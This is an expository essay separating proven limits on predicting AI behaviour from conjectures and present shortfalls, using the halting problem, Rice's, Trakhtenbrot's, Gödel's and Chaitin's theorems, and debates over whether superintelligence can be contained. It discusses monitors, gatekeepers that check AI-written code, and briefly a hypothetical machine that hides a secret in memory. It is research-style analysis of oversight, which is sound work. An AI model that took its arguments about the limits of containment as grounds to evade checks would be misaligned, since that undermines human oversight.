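# Which limits on predicting AI behaviour are proven and which reflect current methods

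## What it means to predict an AI system and to prove a limit

The predictability of an AI system is the extent to which someone can tell in advance how the system will behave. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes predictability as a research field of its own, connects it with legal liability and human control. Liability depends on whether anyone could have foreseen a harm, and a machine is hard for people to control when its actions surprise them.

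Writers who call AI unpredictable mean different things. Some are referring to a theorem about what computers cannot do, and others to a mathematical statement that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. Others mean only that engineers cannot yet inspect a large network and predict what it will do. New methods may soon remove this last kind of limit, but they cannot remove one that a theorem has established.

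### What a neural network computes

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long calculations containing a great many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The smallest unit, a neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Each layer of neurons passes its results to the next, until the last layer produces the output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from more or less arbitrary values and changes them in many small steps, each of which reduces the network's error on some examples. As a result, the people who built a network may have little idea what any particular weight is for.

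A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words or pieces of words such as "ing" and "pre". The full list of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out the exact steps of computation in the transformer, the design behind most language models. The forward pass turns each token into a list of numbers, repeatedly mixes in information from the tokens before it, and ends by giving every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a paragraph, a short program outside the network repeatedly picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the forward pass again. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text as long as the arithmetic comes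 out the same. Above zero it draws at random, and less probable tokens turn up more often as the temperature rises.

Anyone who holds the weights can see all of this. Phuong and Hutter describe a whole GPT-type model, including its training and its text-generating loop, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. The weights take up far more space, but they are only numbers in a file, which some developers publish. In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released all 2.8 trillion parameters of its Kimi K3 model, along with a model card. Anyone with enough hardware can compute what the model will do with a given prompt by running it.

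Artificial networks are unusual because the mathematics is the thing itself, as Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, whereas a physicist's equations for a star may be wrong about the star. On this account, networks are hard to predict because they are hard to understand, not because theory and reality don't match.

Even when every weight of a model is available, "we do not know what it will do" can mean several things. The speaker may mean that nobody has written the prompt yet, or may be asking about all prompts at once. The speaker may also want the answer sooner and with less computation than running the network would take, or want a reason as well as an output. A proof that supports one of these complaints can be irrelevant to the others.

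### The four settings of a prediction claim

The claim that nobody can predict AI has no definite meaning until someone specifies which systems and inputs it covers, how exact the prediction must be, and what the predictor may use.

A claim about predicting AI systems can cover all computer programs, all networks of some type, or one network. Negative results are easiest to get for large families of systems, but those results are the least informative about any particular member. Rice's theorem, for example, rules out a test that works on every program, but most people don't need a test that general. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. A single question is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody can tell which.

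Predicting an AI system also depends on which inputs the prediction covers. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, another's depends on the fog, and two show no pattern that simple formulas would capture. A fleet operator may be content with the average, but a passenger about to set off into the mountains in the rain wants to know how that journey will go, and a regulator may want assurance that no journey will end in a crash. These predictions are about typical inputs, one input and all inputs respectively, and being able to make one of them doesn't guarantee being able to make the others.

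A prediction can specify every token of an answer, some property of it, such as whether it contains an insult, or only a probability. People often want to predict much less than the full text. For example, a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes for wording it did not foresee, but still wants to be sure it will offend nobody.

The remaining question is what the predictor may use, which divides into access and effort. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activity inside the network as it runs, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access lies in between and might include, for example, the probabilities behind each token. "Outside-the-box" access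 means information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as its training data and the findings of internal tests.

As for effort, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds it into the definition of unpredictability:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{p}, v)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of predictors that a budget $b$ of computing time, memory and data allows, $v$ is what actually happens, and $S$ is a penalty that grows as the forecast $\hat{p}$ gets further from $v$. Unpredictability is the average penalty for the best predictor in $\mathcal{F}_b$. A deterministic system has zero unpredictability if the budget covers every computable function, though finding the perfect predictor may be hopeless in practice. A system that fails every time also has zero unpredictability, so a predictable system is not necessarily a good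 one. A larger budget cannot remove the penalty due to chance. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, which has an average squared-error penalty of 0.21. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will answer correctly, uses this definition and restricts information as well as computing resources. For instance, its predictors may have to work without the model's own outputs.

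In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved that an observer who watches a system in one environment cannot always predict what it will do in another, however much data they collect. They assume that the system picks the action that scores best according to its internal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of the system's actions in the observed environment. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Two different internal models fit everything the observer could have seen, and under both, treatment A gives a good result in 40% of patients and treatment B in 60%. The system then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. For these patients, A works in 20% and B in 80% under the first model, while A works in 80% and B in 40% under the second.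 The system would therefore choose B if it had the first model and A if it had the second, and the observer cannot tell which it has from any amount of data on the original patients.

Their theorem gives an exact condition, computable from the observed behaviour, for when the observer can rule out at least one action in the new environment ("weak predictability"). A stricter version covers ruling out all actions but one ("strong predictability"). The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. This limit is real, but it applies only to an observer who has nothing but past behaviour to go on. It does not apply to someone who could query the system about the new patients or run its weights on their records.

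### Two questions, both decidable

Suppose a bank uses a small neural network to accept or refuse loans on the basis of 30 yes-or-no answers. The bank wants to know whether changing answer 17 alone ever changes the decision. There are $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, possible sets of answers. A computer that runs a million forward passes a second can test them all in about 18 minutes. The bank then knows for certain, without anyone having to understand the network's weights.

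A similar question for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is whether any prompt of exactly 1,000 tokens makes a particular token the most probable next one. There are $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ such prompts. Because the list is finite and each forward pass ends, the bank's procedure would settle this question too, so both questions are decidable. But a machine that had tested $10^{18}$ prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than $10^{36}$ by now, a negligible fraction of the total.

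Real models have even more possible inputs. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and room for 131,072 tokens of text, so the number of possible full-length inputs has roughly 694,000 digits. For Kimi K3, which has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and room for 1,048,576, that number has about 5.5 million digits.

The number of possible prompts rules out learning how a language model behaves on all of them by checking each one, but other methods may exist. For example, a much simpler classifier might take 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, multiply each by a weight, add up the results and accept if the total is high enough. It has about $10^{301}$ possible inputs, yet its highest possible total is easy to find by answering "yes" wherever the weight is positive and "no" everywhere else. Whether a large network allows any comparable shortcut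 depends on its structure, so the number of prompts can't settle the question. That number is a greater obstacle for someone with black-box access, who has no weights in which to look for a shortcut. Casper and colleagues write that the number of possible inputs makes a complete understanding intractable *from queries alone*.

### Fast, slow and worst case

Computer scientists have a theory of when shortcuts exist, based on how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size $n$ of the input. If a method takes $n^2$ steps, going from $n = 30$ to $n = 60$ raises the number of steps from 900 to 3,600. If it takes $2^n$ steps, the number rises from about a billion to about $10^{18}$, and the bank's 18 minutes become more than 36,000 years. By convention, a method counts as fast if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of $n$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program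 solves fast in this sense. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check fast.

The question about prompts has the NP form because a single forward pass can check whether a proposed prompt produces the token. Finding such a prompt looks hard. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute set a $1 million prize for resolving it, according to Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*. Most specialists expect the answer to be no (P ≠ NP), but they have no proof. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no fast general method for it exists unless P = NP.

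Nearly every result of this kind has two qualifications that popular accounts tend to omit. The results usually concern the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, which may be very different from the inputs that come up in practice. They are also asymptotic, which means they describe how the required computation grows as inputs grow without limit, not how much is needed at any particular size. By this standard, a method that takes $n^{100}$ steps is classed as fast, although it is unusable even at $n = 2$, and one that takes $1.0001^n$ steps is classed as slow, although it needs only about three steps at $n = 10{,}000$. A worst-case asymptotic theorem about a whole family of networks may still be a reason for pessimism about a single trained network, but that network has a fixed size, so applying the theorem to it requires a separate argument.

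### The four statuses

Any supposed limit on prediction has one of four statuses. One is an unconditional theorem, whose proof relies on no unproved conjecture but which usually has hypotheses. The result of Bellot and colleagues is unconditional, but it covers only systems that choose the best action according to an internal model that was accurate in the original environment. Better engineering cannot remove a limit of this kind while the theorem's hypotheses hold, so avoiding it requires a system or a question that falls outside them.

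A conditional theorem also has a complete proof, but the proof assumes a conjecture such as P ≠ NP. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the limit would lose its support. Proving that a problem is NP-hard normally requires no conjecture, but the usual conclusion, that no fast general method exists for solving it, does require one.

A conjecture is a precise statement that lacks a proof, such as P ≠ NP. There may be excellent evidence for it, but it remains a conjecture until someone proves or refutes it.

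Last, some limits are shortfalls of present methods. Nobody has managed to do the task, but nobody has shown that it is impossible or even stated a precise reason why it should be. Nguyen gives the example that researchers have no robust general way to tell when an input is too unlike the training data for a network to be reliable on it. That problem is serious and perhaps permanent, but for now it only describes the state of the art. The difficulty of understanding what happens inside networks often belongs here too, and can be called "practical opacity" when it comes from present tools and effort rather than from a theorem.

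*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2024) surveys impossibility theorems and sorts them differently, into five categories by mechanism. Deduction covers limits that come from logic itself. Indistinguishability covers cases where the available information fits two different situations equally well (the two medical models would go here). Induction concerns what one can infer from limited data, tradeoffs concern goals that exclude one another, and intractability concerns problems whose solution exists but takes too much computation to find.

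The mechanism of a limit is the reason it arises, and its status is how firmly it has been established; neither determines the other. An intractability result, for example, may be an unconditional theorem or may depend on P ≠ NP. A shortfall of present methods does not belong in a catalogue of theorems. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. They also concluded that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. Ruling out a 99.9% guarantee would require a different theorem.

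## Undecidability: what no program can decide about all other programs

In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is known as the halting problem, and many arguments that AI behaviour cannot be guaranteed start from it. The theorem is unconditional, but people disagree about how much of it applies to AI systems.

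### The halting problem

Some programs clearly halt, such as one that prints one word and ends, and others clearly run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to stop. Other cases are hard. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will perform that action only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is false. Running the program would eventually reveal a counterexample if there is one, but could never show that none exists.

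Turing proved that no single method handles all such cases. Suppose a program D could take the text of any program and any input and always correctly output "halts" or "runs forever". Someone could then use D to write another program, G. Given the text of a program, G runs D to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text, and then does the opposite. When G is given its own text, it loops forever if D outputs "halts" and stops if D outputs "runs forever". D is wrong in both cases, so D cannot exist.

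This proof makes no assumption about how D works, so it covers a superintelligent D as well as a simple one. Strictly, though, it applies to Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. Extending it to every physical device requires the Church–Turing thesis, a widely accepted but unproven hypothesis that a Turing machine can carry out any effective procedure. Fox (2024) defends a physical version of the thesis in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer can simulate any physical system, and a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though more slowly.

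### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that halting is one of many undecidable properties of programs. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what output, if any, a program produces for each input, and *nontrivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that every nontrivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning no program can determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

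The proof turns any question about halting into a question about the chosen property, which is called a reduction. Let S be the property.

1. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and assume that it lacks S. (If it has S, use the property "lacks S" instead. A checker for one is a checker for the other with the answers swapped.)
2. Because S is nontrivial, some program q has it.
3. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program N that, on input x, first runs M on w, throws away the result, then runs q on x and outputs whatever q outputs.
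4. If M halts on w, N always reaches its second stage. It then computes exactly what q computes, so it has S.
5. If M never halts on w, N never finishes its first stage on any input. It then behaves like the program that loops forever, so it lacks S.
6. A checker for S, applied to the text of N, would therefore reveal whether M halts on w. Since M and w could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

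Nobody has to run N at any point. Writing its text is mechanical, and the supposed checker does the rest.

The theorem applies only to semantic properties. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. This property is nontrivial, because some machines have it and others don't, but anyone can decide it by counting the states. Statements of the theorem that cover "any nontrivial property" of a program, which are common in writing about AI, are therefore too broad.

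### The argument about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used a reduction like this one in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that total containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible in principle. They imagine a perfect containment procedure with two parts. The first, Harm(R, D), decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans, where D may be as complex as the state of the world. The second blocks R if the first returns "true", and otherwise lets it run.

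The proof that the first part, Harm, cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I, and then runs a routine called HarmHumans. Running T is harmless in itself because it is an isolated computation. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so a correct version of Harm would solve the halting problem.

This proof is correct, and Fox, who disputes other parts of the paper, accepts that harm in this sense is undecidable. The theorem is about the class of all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans.

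After the paper received wide press coverage, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response says that many popular summaries took the paper to show that complex AI must have unintended consequences. It points out that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

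The main weakness in the popular version of the argument is that the theorem covers an infinite family of questions, while whether one fixed system will ever cause harm is a single question. A single question cannot be undecidable, though it may still be very hard to answer.

Fixing the program does not make halting decidable if its inputs remain unlimited. A Python interpreter is one fixed program, yet whether it halts on a given script is undecidable, because the script can be any program. The added assumption in the 2021 paper has the same effect, because if a machine will run any program it receives, its possible inputs include the whole infinite family of programs. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that a capable system would have little reason to run them. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any Turing machine, but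 people choose their calculations for reasons. CSER's reply was easier to accept in 2021 than it is now that AI agents routinely write and run code, though the programs they write are still far from arbitrary.

### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a checker that always answers and is always right. A checker that sometimes outputs "unknown" can be right every time it does answer. A crude one approves any program whose text contains no harmful operation and outputs "unknown" for the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that anyone judging whether a machine is harmful must, at best, accept a small but positive error rate, but this holds only if the checker has to reach a verdict on every program.

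Pérez-Acle works out what a gatekeeper can achieve when it checks programs submitted by an AI assistant and must back each verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check. If the rule forbids a certain action, then by running the programs the gatekeeper can eventually catch every one that breaks the rule, since the step at which the action occurs is enough evidence. But no gatekeeper can clear every program that obeys the rule.

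Two other rules are harder to check. The first requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives, and the second requires it to eventually answer every request. For either rule, no gatekeeper can confirm all the violations or all the compliant programs. A program that has not answered a request may still do so, and one that has answered a thousand may ignore the next. Pérez-Acle advises rule-writers to require visible actions, such as calling an audit routine before acting, because finite evidence can confirm them.

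Some widely used software already works within these limits. The Linux kernel's verifier for small add-on programs, called eBPF programs, accepts only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Other systems intercept a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, so they don't need to predict what the program will do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can certify alignment across open-ended deployment, citing a 2021 result that whether an action will cause harm is undecidable at runtime. This is a fair objection to a monitor that must foresee every consequence of an action, but it doesn't apply to one that only has to block a specified operation.

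How often a checker that never guesses has to give up depends on the programs it checks. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. Checkers of this kind settled whether a program broke the forbidden-action rule in 98.2% of cases, without a mistake. Of a further 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, about 1.6% broke the rule, and running each program for 128 steps caught every known violator. These programs are tiny and nothing like AI systems, but the results suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone writes them deliberately, as an adversary might.

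Better evidence comes from automatic termination provers, programs that try to prove that other programs halt. Their developers have compared them in public since a demonstration in 2003. According to Termination Portal's *Termination Competition*, participants at that event wrote problems on a blackboard, and teams typed them in and shouted "solved" when their prover succeeded.

One category of the competition is string rewriting, in which a system repeatedly replaces one piece of text with another according to fixed rules. No program can decide, for every such system, whether the replacements must always end. Even so, the 2026 results, presented in July in *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026), include a "huge number of new proofs" in the standard category, 131 of them from one prover, MnM. In another category, most of 16 new examples remained unsolved, and one prover produced a faulty proof, which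 is a reason to have a second, simpler program check the provers' work.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers as an example, but a later result shows that particular cases of an undecidable problem can be solved. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, when started on a blank tape, runs longest or writes the most symbols among all halting machines with the same number of states. Finding busy beavers is undecidable in general. When the paper appeared, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers believed but could not prove that about 40 others would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, confirming that no halting five-state machine runs longer than the known record. Undecidability implies only that the method cannot extend to every number of states.

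### Properties that Rice's theorem leaves out

Fox objects to the 2021 paper on the grounds that many properties people want from AI are not semantic. Rice's theorem covers what a machine computes, but people also care how it does so, including how much time and memory it uses. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, few people would have called it intelligent, however good the replies were. A self-driving bus with less than a second to avoid a cliff cannot behave morally if it deliberates for a minute. Containment may also depend on a machine's inner workings. A machine could write a secret into its memory, where anyone watching could read it, then erase it before producing a harmless output.

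Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. The theorem does not show that intelligence, morality and containment are undecidable if they are not semantic properties. Fox concludes that whether they are undecidable is an open question. Fox is right that this use of the theorem fails if speed is part of what "intelligence" means.

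But Fox also proves that a property can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. A time limit is seldom enough to make a property decidable. Given any program M, we can write a new one that, on an input of length $n$, runs M for $n$ steps. If M has not halted by then, the new program answers immediately, and otherwise it loops forever. If the time limit is reasonably generous, the new program meets it on every input exactly when M never halts. No program can therefore check whether an arbitrary program always meets such a limit, because that check would also decide whether M halts. Fox's argument rules out one proof of undecidability but leaves others possible, though they would need precise definitions of intelligence and morality that nobody has.

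### Finite networks and unlimited memory

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a simpler reason why undecidability does not apply to an ordinary trained network. The network performs a fixed number of simple operations on an input of limited size. A program can therefore try every input to decide whether the network always behaves acceptably, as with the bank's loan network, though this would usually take far too long.

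A language model with fixed weights, finite-precision arithmetic and a bounded context also has only finitely many states. Suppose the surrounding program drops the oldest tokens and lets the model write forever at temperature zero. Some context must eventually recur, and from then on the text repeats. To find out whether the model will ever write a given word, one can run it until the first repeated context. If the program instead picks tokens at random, one can search the finite set of contexts that have some chance of arising.

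Agents complicate this because a program may put a model in a loop that ends only when the model produces a certain output, and Melo and colleagues warn that nothing then guarantees the loop will end. A loop alone does not make it undecidable whether the program halts, because a system with finitely many states must eventually repeat one. The question becomes undecidable when memory is unlimited. If an agent can keep creating files and reading them back, the files can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. For any program, the class of all such agents includes one that simulates it, so Rice's theorem applies to the class. Real disks are finite, so this is an idealisation, but waiting for a state to repeat is still useless in practice when the disk is large.

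*The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that anyone who gives an agent a general-purpose language such as Python and then tries to govern it by analysing its programs is attempting what Rice proved impossible. This is true if the analysis must give a correct verdict on every program. But it is possible to build a checker that refuses any code it cannot clear, and the main problem then is how much useful code it will refuse.

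*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives impossibility results for agents that interact with an environment. These results apply to scores that depend only on the function an agent's program computes, such as its expected reward or its success rate on a benchmark. The paper also shows that expected reward is computable if the number of rounds is limited, there are finitely many possible actions and observations, the agent's computation at each step is capped, and rewards and probabilities are computable fractions. The interaction can then go in only finitely many ways, and a program can work through them all. Limiting the number of rounds is not enough by itself, because an agent might compute forever before its first move.

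Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, misses this boundary. Majumdar defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as doing well enough on a specified distribution of tasks within a fixed budget of time, memory and computation, then uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no program can decide which agents qualify. But the proof of Rice's theorem relies on the program N, which may have to run another machine for an unlimited time. An agent that keeps to a fixed budget cannot do that, so N is not one of these agents. The conclusion might hold for some infinite collections of tasks, but it would need a different proof.

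### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite hardware

Gumbau Mezquita has a more careful reply to the point that real machines are finite, based on Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is") that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a table of which symbol occupies which memory cell at which time.

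The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M. The sentence requires a finite grid of times and tape cells, the right starting position, rows that each follow from the previous one by M's rules, and a halting state at some point. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts. No program can list all the machines that never halt, because running such a program alongside the machine in question would solve the halting problem.

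Gumbau Mezquita concludes that checking a safety property is decidable for one fixed finite system, as Melo and colleagues hold, but not across all possible finite hardware. This is a sound use of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, because each structure is finite but their size has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many cases to check. If a developer caps the memory at a particular number of bits, only finitely many configurations remain and the theorem no longer applies. Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee that covers every size because a system that modifies itself may end up in a configuration nobody planned for. A cap that the system cannot raise would meet that concern, at least in principle.

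Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about the modifications themselves. Suppose that a fixed rule turns each program into its successor, that what the successor computes depends only on what the original computed, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Then, under a further technical condition, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem. The paper also claims that no one can certify a system's lasting safety unless the system has stopped changing what it computes.

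As with halting, the theorem is about all programs, and people can still prove that a particular program will stay safe as it changes. For example, a rule could replace a program that answers every input with 1 with one that always answers 2, then one that always answers 3, and so on forever. Let "safe" mean that a program always gives an answer. The rule may make other programs unsafe, as the theorem requires, for example by turning the one that always answers 0 into an endless loop. But a short proof by induction shows that the program that starts by answering 1 will stay safe through every change.

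### Building only from parts proved safe

Melo and colleagues argue that, because of undecidability, developers should build AI systems from proven parts instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to verify it. Developers would start with a finite set of components and operations that they have proved to have the desired property and to preserve it in combination. Every system built from this set also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

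Programmers already do this for halting. As a commenter notes in the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, programming languages such as Coq accept only programs that are certain to halt. Any such language also excludes some programs that do halt. The approach also suits networks, because a finite stack of layers that each do a fixed amount of computation does a fixed amount in total.

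Safety, however, can be lost when components are combined. A component that reads private files and one that sends emails may each be harmless alone, but together they can leak the files. Melo and colleagues also propose a filter, a "judge" program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a default that it accepts. The judge therefore accepts every output of the combined system, provided that both the network and the judge always halt. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

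They also claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable, which is true only if the length of its inputs is bounded. Consider a program that runs some machine M for as many steps as its input has characters, then prints an insult if M has halted and a greeting if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it prints an insult on some input exactly when M eventually halts. A general method for deciding whether such programs will ever print an insult would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

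### True statements without proofs

Even the answer to a question about a single AI system may be unprovable from a given set of axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system is incomplete if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, meaning that it can neither prove nor refute some of its own statements. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

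A version of the first result follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements about programs. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, we can run M while searching through all the system's proofs for one that M never halts on w. If the system could prove every true statement that a program never halts on a given input, one of the two processes would always finish, and the halting problem would be solvable. It is not, so some program runs forever on some input although the system cannot prove that it does.

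Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given checker cannot certify, provided the checker never approves an unsafe program. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so the checker never issues one, the search never succeeds, and the program is safe. If the checker is $n$ bits long, the program needs only about $n$ bits. Anyone who knows that the checker is reliable can follow this argument and conclude that the program is safe, so the checker is the only one that cannot prove it. The construction also requires the program to act on the checker's verdict about it, and an ordinary network has no way to obtain that verdict.

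Gregory Chaitin found a different form of incompleteness in the 1970s, which uses a measure of information called Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ of zeros and ones is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x) = \min\{|q| : U(q) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed universal computer and $|q|$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings of a million coin tosses have a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than $2^n$ programs are shorter than $n$ bits, so for every $n$ at least one of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ has complexity $n$ or more.

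Chaitin's theorem is that, once $n$ is large enough, a reliable formal system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than $n$. Suppose it could do so for some very large $n$. A program could then search the system's proofs for the first one that some string has complexity greater than $n$, and print that string. The program has to contain the system's rules, which take a fixed number of bits, and $n$, which takes roughly $\log n$ bits. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the program is little more than 10,000 bits long. But it would print a string that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Although most sufficiently long strings have complexity greater than $n$, the system cannot prove this of any of them.

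In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) tries to turn this into a limit on verifying AI safety. Hasan encodes an input, the AI system's output and a safety policy as one string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that, for large enough $n$, a formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "$P(x)$ and $K(x) > n$". Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity.

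The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. By Chaitin's theorem, the second half of the combined statement, about complexity, is unprovable, and this makes the whole statement unprovable regardless of the half about safety. Suppose the policy is that a car must not exceed 50 km/h, and $x$ contains the car's speed and a long, irregular sensor record. The record can make $K(x)$ arbitrarily large, but a verifier can certify every compliant case by reading the speed alone, without proving anything about complexity.

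As a remedy, Hasan proposes that each output come with its own proof of compliance. If the claimed limit were real, this would not avoid it, because an attached proof is still a proof in the same formal system. Gödel's theorem does limit verifiers when compliance depends on an undecidable question, such as whether a program will ever act. But a program can usually check whether a single output complies with a clear policy.

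### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

*The Difficulty of Computing Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) proves a limit similar to, but distinct from, the ones above. It covers problems such as reconstructing a medical image from a small number of measurements, where a network should be accurate and stable, meaning that a tiny change in the measurements should not greatly change the image. For some of these problems, a stable and accurate network exists, but no training algorithm can compute it.

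The limit depends on the accuracy required. For any whole number $K$ greater than 2, there are problems for which no algorithm, even one that uses randomness, can produce a network accurate to $K$ digits with probability above one half. For the same problems, an algorithm can achieve $K-1$ digits but may need an arbitrarily large amount of training data, and can achieve $K-2$ digits with a limited amount. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen also identify conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks.

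This theorem is unconditional, and it helps explain why some networks are unstable even though better ones exist. It limits what training can produce, but anyone with a network's weights can still find its output for any input by running it.

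## Computational irreducibility: whether behaviour can be known without running the system

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with much less work than running it step by step. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who developed the idea in the early 1980s, conjectured that irreducible processes are common even among very simple programs. Irreducibility is a weaker limit than undecidability, since running an irreducible process for $n$ steps always gives its state at step $n$.

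### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells that all update at the same time. A fixed rule determines each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

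Write 1 for black and 0 for white, and let $l$, $c$ and $r$ be the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. Two of the rules are:

$$\text{Rule 90: } l \oplus r \qquad\qquad \text{Rule 30: } l \oplus (c \lor r)$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", and $\oplus$ is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. Under Rule 90, then, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. These are the first eight rows of each pattern, starting from a single black cell:

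```
      Rule 90              Rule 30
  .......#.......      .......#.......
  ......#.#......      ......###......
  .....#...#.....      .....##..#.....
  ....#.#.#.#....      ....##.####....
  ...#.......#...      ...##..#...#...
  ..#.#.....#.#..      ..##.####.###..
  .#...#...#...#.      .##..#....#..#.
  #.#.#.#.#.#.#.#      ##.####..######
```

Rule 90 has a formula for every cell. Because each cell is the sum of two cells in the row above, the pattern is Pascal's triangle with odd numbers in black and even numbers in white. The cell $x$ places to the right of centre in row $t$ is

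$$a(t,x) = \binom{t}{(t+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

if $t+x$ is even and the cell lies inside the triangle, and is white otherwise. There is no need to calculate the binomial coefficient itself. $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of $k$ stands above a 1 in the binary form of $t$. For the cell 40 places right of centre in row 1,000, $k$ is 520. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000, so the cell is black. Two places further right, $k$ is 521, which ends in a 1 where 1,000 has a 0, so that cell is white. Comparing ten digits replaces about a million cell updates.

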